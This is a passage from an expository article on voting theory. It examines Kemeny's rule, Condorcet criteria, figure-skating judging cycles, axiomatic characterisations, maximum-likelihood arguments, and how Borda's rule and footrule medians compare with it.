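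To derive the lower figure, suppose a ranking has y above x with k candidates between them, and a share α of voters prefer x to y. We could move x up to just above y, or move y down to just below x. For each candidate z in between, every voter who prefers x to y also prefers x to z or z to y. The changes in average distance from the two moves therefore add up to at most 2(1 − 2α) + 2k(1 − α). This sum is negative if α exceeds (k + 1)/(k + 2), so at least one of the moves lowers the total distance. Since k is at most m − 2, a share above 1 − 1/m is always enough.

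No lower threshold would work. For any α between 1/2 and 1 − 1/m, if a share α/2 of voters submit K, x, y, another α/2 submit x, y, K, and the rest submit y, K, x, then the only Kemeny median is again y, K, x.

### Cycles among Olympic skaters

These cases would matter little if cycles never occurred in practice. Truchon looked for cycles in figure skating, where each judge's marks served only to rank the skaters and an International Skating Union rule combined the rankings. Until 1998 the rule compared skaters first by their median position. The Union then switched to a variant of Copeland's rule, with Borda's rule to break ties.

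The data cover 30 Olympic competitions from 1976 to 2002, counting short and free programmes separately. Truchon reports 19 cycles in 12 of the competitions. The largest involves nine skaters and comes from the women's short programme of 1988. In that competition, the old rule ranked one skater 15th and another 19th, although a majority of judges placed the 19th-ranked skater higher.

The count of 19 includes cycles that contain a tied pair. These do not by themselves force a ranking to overturn any majority, because the tied pair can be ranked in either order. One of the 19 sets of skaters is also a subset of another. Seven of the listed cycles consist entirely of strict majorities, and the largest of these has six skaters.

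Truchon found even this surprising. Under models that assume evenly balanced preferences, the chance of a cycle among three candidates with nine voters is between 5.6% and 17%. Judges who watch the same performances should agree more closely than such models assume, which should make cycles rarer. But a long list contains many sets of three in which a cycle can arise. The women's short programme of 2002, with 27 skaters, had 2,925. The skating data are good evidence that cycles occur when a group ranks many candidates, but weak evidence about elections with three candidates.

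Most of the cycles involved skaters in the middle of the field. Every competition had a Condorcet winner except the women's free programmes of 1992 and 1994, in which two skaters tied for that title.

The 2002 short programme shows how Kemeny's rule handles cycles. The extended criterion fixes the places of 18 of the 27 skaters. The other nine form two groups, one of six skaters (labelled F to K) and one of three (T, U and V).

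In the group of six, majorities prefer F to G, G to H, H to I, I to J, J to K and K to F. Only 31 of the 720 possible orders have no adjacent pair that contradicts a majority. Four of these 31 tie as Kemeny rankings: FIGHJK, FGHKIJ, FGHJKI and FGHIJK. All four put F first and so overturn the majority for K over F.

To choose among tied medians, Truchon suggests ordering the candidates by their average position across all of them, provided that the result agrees with one of the medians. Here the average gives FGHIJK, which is one of the four medians. In the group of three, T beats V, V beats U and U beats T, and the medians are UTV and TVU. Their average gives TUV, which is not a median. It places T directly above U and U directly above V, although a majority prefers the opposite order for each pair. Truchon therefore rejects the average and picks one of the two medians.

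### Kemeny's rule with tied rankings

Ballots often contain ties, and the group may also accept ties in the result. Kemeny's original distance covers both, counting 2 for a reversed pair and 1 for a pair that only one ranking ties. Suppose p voters prefer x to y, q prefer y to x and t tie them. The cost of each possible result for the pair is then:

| Result | Cost |
|---|---|
| x above y | 2q + t |
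| y above x | 2p + t |
| x and y tied | p + q |

Placing x above y adds less to the total distance than tying them only if p > q + t, which means that more than half of all voters prefer x. A lead among the voters who express a preference isn't enough. For example, suppose two voters prefer a to b, one prefers b to a and two tie them. The total distance is 4 with a first, 6 with b first and 3 with a tie. The only Kemeny ranking is a tie, although a beats b by 2 to 1. The Condorcet criterion and the extended criterion therefore both fail if a "majority" means more voters for than against.

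The failure also appears in an example that Akbari and Escobedo use to illustrate their notation in *Approximate Condorcet Partitioning*, where six judges rank six items. For every pair, more judges prefer the lower-numbered item than the higher-numbered one, so the extended criterion requires the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Three judges prefer item 2 to item 3, two prefer item 3, and one ties them. Placing item 2 above item 3 adds 5 to the total distance from the judges' rankings, and so does tying them. One of the two Kemeny rankings ties items 2 and 3.

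*A new binary programming formulation and social choice property* (Yoo and Escobedo, 2020) introduced a replacement, the Non-strict Extended Condorcet Criterion. It requires the consensus ranking to place a group above the rest when, for every member x and every outsider y, the voters who prefer x to y outnumber those who prefer y to x and those who tie them combined. If no ballot contains ties, it matches the original criterion.

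Kemeny's rule satisfies the replacement, and the proof is similar to the one for neighbours. If a median tied some members of the group with some outsiders, splitting the tie with the members on top would lower the cost of every pair it separates. If a set of tied outsiders stood directly above a set of tied members (either set may be a single candidate), exchanging the two sets would lower the cost. So neither arrangement can occur in a median.

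The original criterion still holds if ballots can contain ties but the consensus ranking cannot. The costs of placing x above y and y above x then differ by 2(p − q) because the tied votes cancel, so the earlier argument applies. Truchon proves the criterion in this setting.

Whether a group should allow ties in the result depends on what a tie on a ballot means. If a judge considers two skaters equally good, the tie is an opinion, so it makes sense to count it towards a tied result. But if a voter ties two candidates because she knows nothing about either, counting her tie this way gives weight to an opinion she doesn't hold.

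### Comparing favourites in sets of three

Some critics reject the Condorcet criterion. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard, 2020) uses an example from Baldiga and Green (2013) in which 49 of 100 voters submit abc, 48 submit cba and 3 submit bca. Candidate b beats a by 51 to 49 and c by 52 to 48, so b is the Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule returns bca, which puts a last even though 49 voters rank a first and only 3 rank b first.

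Gilbert and colleagues propose a family of rules that also compare larger sets of candidates. Their distance between two rankings is the number of sets of at least two and at most k candidates in which the rankings have different favourites. For k = 2, this is the Kendall tau distance. The 3-wise Kemeny rule uses k = 3 and chooses the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. The table gives the totals for the example.

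| Ranking | Disagreements on pairs | Disagreements on the set of three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 150 | 51 | 201 |
| cba | 150 | 52 | 202 |
| cab | 152 | 52 | 204 |
| acb | 154 | 51 | 205 |
| bca | 146 | 97 | 243 |
| bac | 148 | 97 | 245 |

The 3-wise rule returns abc, so its winner, a, loses both pairwise votes. The second-best ranking is the reverse, cba, with only one more disagreement.

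The 3-wise distance gives more weight to disagreements near the top. Swapping the first two of ten candidates adds 9 to the distance, because it changes the favourite in one pair and in eight sets of three. Swapping the last two adds only 1. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem*, defend this weighting by arguing that voters typically think carefully about a short list of favourites and order the rest almost at random. Kemeny's rule gives the random part of the ballot as much weight as the rest, so the random part can change the result. This defence is much weaker for judges or search engines that assess every item with the same care.

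The 3-wise rule is still a median rule under a proper distance, so it keeps reinforcement and the majority-ballot property. A candidate who is first on more than half of the ballots still wins, because that candidate is most voters' favourite in every set that contains it. The Condorcet-type properties fail because swapping neighbours x and y changes the favourite both in that pair and in every set of three that contains x, y and a candidate below them both. In the example, abc has a directly above b although 51 voters prefer b. Swapping them would remove 2 disagreements on the pair but add 46 on the set of three.

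A candidate can win every pairwise vote by a larger margin and still not come first in a 3-wise median. Suppose four voters submit the ranking yxzw, four submit zwxy and two submit xyzw. Candidate x beats each of the others by 6 to 4. But in the set {x, y, z}, y is the favourite of four voters and x of only two, and the same is true in {x, y, w}. The only 3-wise median is yxzw, with a total distance of 42, against 44 for xyzw.

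In *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes*, Phung and Hamel prove that x is certain to come first if it wins every pairwise vote with at least three-quarters of the voters. They also state that two-thirds is not enough, but a full two-thirds does guarantee first place. Any smaller share fails to guarantee it when there are enough candidates.

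To see this, take any ranking in which x is not first and move x to the top. This reduces disagreements on the pairs whose order changes. Now take any set {x, z, w} whose favourite changes from z to x. At least two-thirds of voters prefer x to z and at least two-thirds prefer x to w, so at least one-third prefer x to both. At most one-third prefer z to x, so z is the favourite of at most one-third. The move therefore never increases disagreements on a set of three, and the total falls.

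## Two arguments that single out Kemeny's rule

Every median rule satisfies reinforcement, and several rules that violate reinforcement follow the pairwise majorities. Kemeny's rule does both, and Young and Levenglick proved that it is the only neutral rule that does, given a precise definition of "follow the majorities". A separate argument, which goes back to Condorcet, assumes that one ranking is correct and that each voter makes mistakes in estimating it. Under a simple model of those mistakes, Kemeny's rule returns the ranking most likely to be correct.

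### The theorem of Young and Levenglick

The theorem covers rules that assign a non-empty set of rankings, the outcomes, to every profile. Kemeny's rule is the only such rule that is neutral, satisfies reinforcement and meets two conditions on any candidates x and y:

- Majority condition: if more voters prefer x to y than y to x, no outcome has y directly above x.
- Tie condition: if equally many voters prefer each, then for every outcome with x directly above y, the same ranking with x and y exchanged is also an outcome.

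Kemeny's rule meets both, by the argument about neighbours in the previous section. The theorem doesn't assume anonymity, which follows from the other conditions.

Together, the two conditions are stronger than the Condorcet criterion, which requires only that a Condorcet winner come first. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer 2024) points out that the theorem is often stated with such a weaker condition, most prominently in a 2016 handbook chapter by Zwicker. In that form the theorem is false. Suppose a group uses Kemeny's rule and breaks ties by choosing the medians with the lowest squared Spearman total, the measure behind Borda's rule. This combined rule is neutral, satisfies reinforcement and the majority condition, and always puts a Condorcet winner first. But it differs from Kemeny's rule on the two ballots acb and bac. Both voters prefer a to c, and b ties with each of the others, so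 Kemeny's rule returns abc, acb and bac. The combined rule returns only abc, which violates the tie condition.

### How the proof works

Much of the proof depends on the tie condition. Young and Levenglick need it only for a candidate who ties with every other candidate, and they call this weaker requirement quasi-Condorcet. They regard such a candidate as no better and no worse than any other, so if the rule returns a ranking, it must also return every ranking that results from moving this candidate to a different place.

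The proof first shows that the rule's outcomes depend only on the majority margins. Let P and Q be two electorates with the same margins, and let R be a third whose ballots are the reversals of those in P. Merging P with R ties every pair of candidates, so any candidate can move anywhere and the rule must return all rankings. The same holds for Q merged with R. Since P and R together return every ranking, reinforcement implies that merging all three electorates gives the outcomes of Q. Since Q and R together also return every ranking, the same merger gives the outcomes of P. So P and Q have the same outcomes. Anonymity follows, since trading ballots changes no margin.

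Next, suppose that a beats b and every other pair is tied. With three candidates, c can stand anywhere, so the rule returns either the three rankings with a above b, the three with b above a, or all six. By neutrality, it treats every pair the same way. A single ballot abc has the same margins as the sum of three such patterns, one for each pair. If the rule follows the majority on each pair, abc is the only ranking returned for all three patterns, so by reinforcement it is the outcome. If the rule follows the minority, the outcome is cba. If it returns all six rankings for each pattern, it also does so for this ballot. Young and Levenglick extend the argument to any number of candidates by induction. The rest of the proof concerns rules that follow the majority on a single pair.

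With three candidates, five patterns of margins cover every profile in which abc is a Kemeny median. The table lists the outcomes that the axioms force.

| Pattern of margins | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Every pair tied | all six rankings |
| a beats b, other pairs tied | abc, acb, cab |
| b beats c, other pairs tied | abc, bac, bca |
| a beats c, other pairs tied | abc, acb, bac |
| a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, by equal margins | abc, bca, cab |

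Only the cycle, produced by Condorcet's three ballots abc, bca and cab, needs a further argument. Rotating the candidates' names leaves these ballots unchanged, so by neutrality the outcomes are the three ballots, their three reversals or all six rankings. The last two options both include bac. If bac were an outcome of the cycle, adding a fourth voter whose ballot alone gives only bac would leave bac as the sole outcome. But the four ballots leave a tied with both b and c, while b beats c by 3 to 1, so the outcomes must be abc, bac and bca. The outcomes of the cycle are therefore the three ballots, as under Kemeny's rule.

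Every other case is a sum of these patterns. Suppose three voters submit abc, two submit bca and two submit cab. Then a beats b by a margin of 3, b beats c by 3, and c beats a by 1. These margins are the sum of one cycle, two copies of "a beats b" and two copies of "b beats c". Only abc is an outcome of all three patterns, so by reinforcement it is the only outcome for these seven voters. The same calculation works whenever abc is a Kemeny median, and renaming the candidates covers the other medians.

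For four or more candidates, Young and Levenglick treat the margins of a profile as a point in a space with one axis for each pair of candidates. For any ranking r, the points at which the rule returns r form a convex region, because reinforcement keeps r as an outcome when two such profiles merge. The regions of two rankings r and s share at most a boundary, so a hyperplane separates them. Each pair of candidates can therefore be given a weight such that the weighted sum of the margins is at least 0 wherever the rule returns r and at most 0 wherever it returns s.

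The earlier results determine these weights. If r and s agree on a pair, consider the profile in which the majority ranks that pair as they do and all other pairs are tied. Both r and s are outcomes, so the weighted sum must be 0, and so must the weight of that pair. For pairs on which r and s differ, we use the cycle. For example, the rankings abcd and bcad differ on {a, b} and {a, c}. If a, b and c form an even cycle and d ties with everyone, both rankings are outcomes and the weighted sum is again 0. Since a beats b and loses to c by the same margin, these two pairs must have equal weight.

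This step links all the disputed pairs if r and s are neighbouring corners of a solid that has one corner for each ranking. The rankings abcd and badc, for example, are not neighbours, because they differ only on {a, b} and {c, d}, which share no candidate. If r and s are neighbours, the rule can return r only if the margins on the disputed pairs add up in favour of r or cancel, which means that r's Kendall total is no higher than that of s. By a standard fact of linear programming, if no neighbour beats a corner, no other corner beats it, so every outcome is a Kemeny median. The proof then moves along edges from one tied median to the next to show that the rule returns them all.

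Exactly three rules are neutral and quasi-Condorcet and satisfy reinforcement: Kemeny's rule, the rule that returns the reverse of every Kemeny median, and the trivial rule that always returns all rankings. With at least two candidates, Kemeny's rule is the only one of the three that, given a single voter, returns only that voter's ranking.

### Where a critic can resist

Borda's rule and the footrule are neutral and satisfy reinforcement, so a supporter of either must reject the quasi-Condorcet requirement. For example, on the ballots acb and bac, Borda's rule gives a 3 points, b 2 and c 1, and returns only abc. A supporter can argue that b belongs in the middle, because its tie with a, which beat c on both ballots, is indirect evidence that b is better than c. The quasi-Condorcet requirement excludes such evidence and allows b in any position. Young and Levenglick treat the requirement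 as evident, but it begs the question against anyone who thinks the comparison of two candidates should reflect how each did against the others.

Reinforcement is also open to challenge. Young and Levenglick prove that no rule that returns only winners can satisfy both the corresponding property and Condorcet's principle.

### Other routes to the same rule

Young gave a second characterisation in 1988, which Lederer restates. It replaces the Condorcet conditions with requirements on smaller sets of candidates. If an outcome ranks x directly above y, then "x above y" must also be an outcome when only those two are ranked. The two-candidate result may depend only on how the voters order x and y. If it is a tie, swapping x and y in the original outcome must give another outcome. Only Kemeny's rule satisfies these conditions together with anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and respect for a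 lone voter's ranking.

The argument derives majority rule from the two-candidate case. Suppose 8 of 13 voters prefer x to y. Each of the five opponents can be paired with a supporter. Anonymity and neutrality force a tie in each pair, the three remaining voters agree on x, and reinforcement makes x the winner. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) states a version that combines anonymity, neutrality, unanimity and reinforcement with independence at the top and at the bottom, which concern removing the first or last candidate of an outcome. Removing candidates from both ends eventually leaves two neighbours, so the same two-candidate argument applies.

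*Update monotone preference rules* (Can and Storcken, 2013) instead uses a condition on changing ballots. Suppose a voter changes her ballot by reversing only pairs on which she disagreed with a chosen ranking. Update monotonicity requires that this ranking remain chosen. Kemeny's rule satisfies the condition because the ranking's total distance from the ballots falls by the number of pairs reversed, and no other ranking's total can fall by more. Can and Storcken prove that Kemeny's rule is the only update monotone rule that is neutral, satisfies Pareto dominance and reinforcement, and depends only on pairwise comparisons.

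Borda's rule belongs to that group, so it must fail. With the ballots acb, bac and bac, a and b have 4 points each and c has 1, so abc and bac are both outcomes. If the first voter changes her ballot to abc, b rises to 5 points and bac becomes the only outcome, even though she now fully supports abc.

The condition depends on what counts as moving closer to an outcome. In Example 1 (two ballots abc, three bac, two cab), Kemeny's rule returns abc. If one of the cab voters switches to bac, her Kendall tau distance to abc falls from 2 to 1, but b now beats a by 4 to 3 and the outcome becomes bac. Her new ballot is closer to abc overall, but it reverses her ranking of a and b, which had agreed with abc. In *Impossibilities with Kemeny updating*, Can and Storcken study a strong monotonicity condition that requires an outcome to remain when ballots get closer to it and allows no new outcomes to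 appear. They prove that the only rules that satisfy this condition and respect unanimity are dictatorial.

Some characterisations do without reinforcement. Can, Pourpouneh and Storcken (2022), in *An axiomatic re-characterization of the Kemeny rule*, show that Kemeny's rule is the only one that is unbiased, monotone, strongly tie-breaking, strongly gradual and "weighed tournamental" (the pairwise margins determine the outcome). None of the five conditions follows from the others. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) shows that, for three candidates, a rule that returns a single ranking must choose a Kemeny median if it is strategyproof, agrees with the majority verdicts when they form a ranking, and satisfies anonymity, a weakened neutrality and cancellation (adding two voters with opposite rankings changes nothing). Lederer and colleagues proved a parallel theorem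 for the mean ranking, with a proportionality condition in place of the majority condition.

### A common frame for Kemeny's rule and positional rules

Lederer's bivariate scoring rules include both Kemeny's rule and the positional rules, such as Borda's rule and plurality. A voter who places x at position i and y at a lower position j gives s(i, j) points to "x above y" and takes the same number from "y above x". A ranking's score is the sum of the points for all its ordered pairs, and the ranking with the highest score wins. Setting every s(i, j) to 1 gives Kemeny's rule. Setting s(i, j) to the difference between the points that a positional rule awards for positions i and j gives that positional rule. For Borda's rule, this difference is j − i.

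Lederer proves that these are exactly the rules that satisfy reinforcement, anonymity, neutrality, faithfulness, continuity and local agenda consistency. Faithfulness concerns a lone voter's order of two candidates. Continuity requires that enough copies of one electorate outweigh any fixed group of other voters. Local agenda consistency requires that if some candidates appear consecutively in an outcome, their order in it is also an outcome when the voters rank only those candidates.

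Two further conditions separate the two kinds of rule. Full agenda consistency drops the restriction to adjacent candidates, so deleting any candidate must leave the order of the others unchanged. Of the two kinds, only the positional rules satisfy this condition. Independence of infeasible alternatives, which only Kemeny's rule satisfies, requires the outcome to depend only on how voters order the candidates under consideration.

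Lederer's example has three ballots abcd, two bcda and two cdab, with d no longer available. Borda's rule, counting points on the full ballots, gives a 11 points, b 12 and c 13, and returns cba. Kemeny's rule returns the reverse, abc. If b also drops out, Borda's rule still places c above a, but Kemeny's rule switches from a above c to c above a, because c beats a by 4 to 3. However, Kemeny's outcome would be the same if d had never been on the ballots, whereas Borda's rule would then give a 8 points, b 7 and c 6, and return abc.

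Independence forces all pairs of positions to count equally. Suppose one voter has a at position i and b at position j, and another has them the other way round. Their points cancel, so a and b tie. Now the first voter moves a and b to positions i′ and j′, with a still above b. Independence requires the tie to remain, so s(i′, j′) must equal s(i, j). By Arrow's theorem, only a dictatorship can satisfy both conditions together with Pareto dominance. The simple Condorcet criterion also singles out Kemeny's rule among bivariate scoring rules, because no other rule of this kind always puts a Condorcet winner first.

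### The most likely correct ranking

The statistical argument applies when the candidates have a true order of merit, such as when judges rate the accuracy of several forecasts. In Condorcet's model, a voter compares each pair of candidates separately and is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, each time. If the comparisons form a cycle, the voter discards them all and starts again. Statisticians now usually name this model after Colin Mallows, who published on it in 1957.

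Let M be the number of pairs and let r be the true ranking. A ballot s that disagrees with r on d(s, r) pairs requires that many errors and M − d(s, r) correct comparisons, so its probability is proportional to

p^(M − d(s, r)) · (1 − p)^d(s, r).

Dividing by the constant p^M and writing φ for (1 − p)/p gives

P(s | r) = φ^d(s, r) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities of all ballots add up to 1. Renaming the candidates turns any true ranking into any other without changing Z. If n voters make their errors independently, their probabilities multiply, and the probability of the whole profile is φ^T(r) / Zⁿ, where T(r) is the Kendall total of r. Since φ is less than 1, this is largest when T(r) is smallest. The Kemeny medians are therefore the most likely true rankings, whatever the value of p. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, remark that probability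 theory was still in its infancy in Condorcet's day and that the result had to wait two centuries for recognition, until Young's paper of 1988.

Young's example has 13 voters. Eight prefer a to b, eleven prefer b to c, and seven prefer c to a, so the majorities form a cycle. (Six ballots abc, five bca and two cab would produce these counts.) The table gives the probability that each of the six possible rankings is the true one, assuming all were equally likely before the vote.

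| Ranking | Kendall total | Probability if p = 0.6 | Probability if p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 14 | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| bca | 16 | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| bac | 17 | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| cab | 22 | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| acb | 23 | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| cba | 25 | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The ranking abc overturns the weakest of the three majorities, the 7-to-6 majority for c over a. It is the most likely ranking at both values of p, but at p = 0.55 it is still probably wrong.

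### How much depends on the error model

The model partly accounts for the objection that voters should find it easier to tell the best candidate from the worst than from the second best, because discarding cycles makes ballots more likely to order distant candidates correctly. With three candidates and p = 0.6, a completed ballot correctly orders neighbours in the true ranking 60% of the time, and the best and worst candidates 66% of the time.

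The model also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. If each voter i has her own probability pᵢ of being right, the most likely ranking minimises the sum of the voters' distances, with voter i's distance weighted by log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)). A voter who is right 80% of the time counts about 3.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. A group that knows how accurate its voters are would therefore have to give up anonymity to find the most likely ranking.

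The argument also depends on independence between voters. A voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator if it always returns the most likely truth under some error model. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, show that every rule meets this definition if voters need not be independent, so the argument would support any rule. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) reports that when voters are independent, no rule that violates reinforcement can meet it, which excludes Copeland's rule and ranked pairs.

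But the same argument also supports other medians. If a distance d stays the same when the candidates' names change, and the probability of a ballot is proportional to φ^d(s, r), then Z is again the same for every true ranking, so the most likely truth is the median under d. The best estimate is the footrule median if errors follow the footrule, Borda's ranking if they follow the squared Spearman measure, and the mean ranking if they follow the squared Kendall tau distance. For the ballots of Example 1, the most likely truth is abc under Mallows' model but bac under footrule errors.

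The case for Kemeny's rule therefore depends on how plausible it is that errors arise pair by pair. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call Mallows' model somewhat unrealistic and attribute its popularity partly to its single noise parameter. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah also warn that real errors can take unpredictable forms.

The choice of model matters less when there are many ballots. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, with enough voters, every rule satisfying the majority principle almost certainly recovers the true ranking whenever more distant ballots are less likely. These rules include Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs. The result holds whether distance is measured by Kendall tau, the footrule or the largest displacement of any candidate, and it also covers a class of rules based on positions.

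Under Mallows' model, Kemeny's rule with random tie-breaking needs the fewest ballots of any rule to reach a given chance of recovering the truth. Being the maximum-likelihood rule does not guarantee this, since Caragiannis and colleagues construct another error model in which the maximum-likelihood rule needs more ballots than necessary. Kemeny's advantage over other majority-based rules is limited, because for all of these rules, including Kemeny's, the number of ballots needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, and no rule can improve on that rate. Plurality, by contrast, needs exponentially many ballots.

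### The best candidate can differ from the top of the best ranking

A group that needs only a winner should ask which candidate is most likely to be the best, and Young noticed that this candidate need not top the most likely ranking. In his example, the chance that a is best is the sum of the chances of abc and acb, and the chance that b is best is the sum of the chances of bac and bca. At p = 0.6, a leads b by 56% to 41%. At p = 0.55, b leads a by 45% to 43%, although abc is still the most likely ranking. The lead switches at p ≈ 0.558.

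When p is close to one half, φ is close to 1, and φ^T is approximately 1 − (1 − φ)T. The most likely best candidate is then the one for which the rankings that put it first have the lowest average Kendall total. Among these rankings, each pair of other candidates appears equally often in either order, so those pairs add the same amount to the average whichever candidate is first. The averages differ only in the number of times that voters place someone else above the first candidate, and Borda's rule elects the candidate for whom this number is smallest. In Young's example, it is 12 for a, 10 for b and 17 for c.

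Elkind and Shah write that Young's analysis "appears to be flawed" because his calculations seem to allow cyclic comparisons, although he meant to study rankings. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) corrected and extended the analysis. When voters are very inaccurate, every most likely best candidate is a Borda winner, and when they are very accurate, every such candidate is first in some Kemeny median. Elkind and Shah show that if both the truth and the ballots may contain cycles, the most likely best candidate with very accurate voters is instead the one whose pairwise defeats have the smallest total margin.

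The 2012 paper also shows that when voters are inaccurate, the best rule for getting the first k places in the right order changes with k, from Borda's when k is 1 to Kemeny's when k covers the whole list.

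## The case for positions: footrule, Hamming and Borda

Kemeny's rule uses only the order of each pair of candidates on a ballot. A voter who places x directly above y counts as much towards "x above y" as a voter who places x first and y last. Supporters of positional methods think this throws information away, because the second voter probably cares more about the choice between x and y.

*A Hybrid Distance-Based Ideal-Seeking Consensus Ranking Model* (Tavana, LoPinto and Smither, 2007) gives an example in which seven committee members at the Kennedy Space Center rank five proposed space-shuttle projects. Four members rank project 4 above project 3, by 1, 1, 3 and 4 places. The other three rank project 3 above project 4, by 3, 3 and 4 places. Project 4 beats every other project by majority, so Kemeny's rule puts it first and returns the order 4, 3, 5, 1, 2. But the gaps total 10 places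 in favour of project 3 and 9 in favour of project 4, so Borda's rule puts project 3 above project 4 and returns the order 3, 4, 1, 5, 2.

Cook and Kress built a method that explicitly treats gaps between positions as strength of preference. As Tavana and colleagues describe it, the scale can have more positions than alternatives, so a judge can leave some empty. An ordinary ranking has no empty positions, and the gap between two candidates is one more than the number of candidates between them. That gap measures strength of preference only if the voter sees the steps between adjacent places as roughly equal. A member who ranks project 3 first and project 4 last may think that all five projects are about equally good.

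### Borda's rule as a least-squares ranking

Borda's rule returns the rankings with the smallest total of squared position differences. To see this, let P(x) be the sum of candidate x's positions on the n ballots. The total for a ranking r is

Σ (r(x) − s(x))² = n · Σ r(x)² + Σ s(x)² − 2 · Σ r(x) · P(x),

where the sums that involve s run over all candidates x and all ballots s, and the others run over candidates only. The first term on the right is the same for every ranking, because the positions are always 1 to m. The second depends only on the ballots. The best ranking is therefore the one with the largest Σ r(x) · P(x).

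Suppose r places x above y although P(x) is greater than P(y). Swapping them raises this sum by (r(y) − r(x)) · (P(x) − P(y)), which is positive. So the best ranking lists the candidates from the lowest P to the highest. Since x's Borda score is nm − P(x), this is the Borda order.

Kendall also proposed sorting candidates by the sum of their positions. Tavana and colleagues call this method, known as Borda–Kendall, the most widely used in practice because it is easy to calculate. In *On the Borda-Kendall Consensus Method for Priority Ranking Problems*, Cook and Seiford (1982) proposed a "minimum variance" method and showed that it matches Borda–Kendall when there are no ties. They also found that Borda–Kendall does not perform as claimed when there are ties.

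Another argument for Borda's rule is that adding a Condorcet cycle to a profile never changes the Borda order, though it can change Kemeny's. The cycle's ballots, abc, bca and cab, put each candidate once in each position, so they add the same number of points to every candidate. Suppose three voters submit bac and two submit abc, so that both rules return bac. If we add two copies of the cycle, six ballots in all, Borda's rule still returns bac, with 14 points for b, 13 for a and 6 for c. But a now beats b by 6 to 5 and c by 7 to 4, and Kemeny's rule returns abc.

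*Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Duddy, Piggins and Zwicker, 2014) describes a general version of this argument. Zwicker showed how to split any profile into a part that tends towards a cycle and a part that does not, and proved that the Borda order is the majority order of the second part. In the profile of eleven ballots, the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a are 1, 7 and −3. The cyclic part is their average, 5/3. Subtracting it from each margin leaves −2/3, 16/3 and −14/3, so b now beats a, and both beat c.

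Duddy and colleagues call Donald Saari the most prominent advocate of the view that Borda's rule is the best way to resolve cycles. The argument assumes that Condorcet's cycle is a tie between the candidates and so should have no effect. Under Kemeny's rule, however, the cycle favours three rankings (abc, bca and cab) over the other three. Someone who accepts this has no reason to cancel the cycle, and will not be surprised that adding cycles helps abc against bac.

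### The footrule and the assignment problem

The footrule has its own uniqueness theorem. In *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation* (1978), Wade Cook and Lawrence Seiford wrote each ranking as a list of the candidates' positions, set out axioms for a distance between such lists, and proved that only the footrule satisfies them.

The footrule violates Kemeny's betweenness condition but satisfies a positional version of it. In this version, s lies between r and t if every candidate's position in s is between its positions in r and t, inclusive. The footrule distances from r to s and from s to t add up to the distance from r to t exactly when this holds. For example, bac lies between abc and cba in Kemeny's sense but not in the positional sense, because b is second in both abc and cba but first in bac.

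Cook and Seiford also showed that finding a footrule median is an assignment problem, like giving each of several workers a different job at the lowest total cost. A candidate's contribution to the footrule total depends only on its own position, so we can work out in advance what each position would cost. For Example 1 (two ballots abc, three bac, two cab), the costs are:

| Candidate | Cost in first place | Cost in second place | Cost in third place |
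|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| b | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| c | 10 | 7 | 4 |

For example, placing a first adds 5 to the total distance because five voters have it second. A ranking uses one cell from each row and one from each column. The ranking bac has the smallest total, 6 + 2 + 4 = 12, while abc has a total of 5 + 5 + 4 = 14.

Standard algorithms find the best footrule ranking quickly even for long lists, so the footrule also serves as a fast substitute for Kemeny's rule. The same approach works for the Hamming and squared Spearman measures. It doesn't work for Kendall tau, because the distance that a candidate's position adds depends on which other candidates are above it.

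For the seven committee members at the Kennedy Space Center, the assignment problem has four solutions, each with a total footrule distance of 44. Projects 3 and 4 take the first two places in either order, projects 1 and 5 take the next two in either order, and project 2 comes last. The footrule therefore does not settle the order of either pair on which Borda's and Kemeny's rules disagree.

### Majorities that positional medians overturn

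In Example 1, the majority verdicts form the ranking abc. The table gives each ranking's total distance from the ballots.

| Ranking | Kendall tau | Footrule | Hamming | Cayley | Squared Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 7 | 14 | 12 | 7 | 18 |
| bac | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| acb | 10 | 20 | 17 | 10 | 26 |
| bca | 11 | 22 | 18 | 11 | 30 |
| cab | 13 | 20 | 12 | 7 | 36 |
| cba | 14 | 24 | 17 | 10 | 38 |

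The footrule, Hamming and Cayley medians are all bac, so these rules violate the majority principle and the Condorcet criterion. The two cab voters give a its majority over b, but under the footrule their ballot is at distance 4 from both abc and bac. They therefore don't affect the choice between these two rankings, and the other five voters prefer bac by 3 to 2. Under Hamming and Cayley, the cab ballot is closer to bac than to abc, because cab and bac both put a in second place, so these two votes count toward bac.

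This result is hard to defend as a judgment about preferences. A majority prefers candidate a to b, and a also has the better average position. Only the number of first places, 3 to 2, favours b. Borda's rule gives 9 points to a, 8 to b and 4 to c, and returns abc.

Aubin and colleagues prove that the Condorcet criterion fails for the Hamming and Cayley distances, whether or not one raises the distances to a power before adding them. They also prove that it fails for medians under the whole Minkowski family,

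d(r, s) = (Σ |r(x) − s(x)|^q)^(1/q), with q ≥ 1.

Setting q = 1 gives the footrule, and q = 2 gives the square root of the squared Spearman measure. Higher values of q give more weight to the largest displacements.

Aubin and colleagues use a different profile, but Example 1 also works for every q. If the distance between abc and bac is 1, then cab is at distance 2 from bac and t from abc, where t^q = 2^(q−1) + 1. The total distances are 3 + 2t for abc, 4 + 3t for acb and 6 for bac. Since x^q is convex, 1.5^q is at most the average of 1 and 2^q, which is less than t^q. So t is greater than 1.5, and bac has a lower total than abc and acb, which means no median ranks a first.

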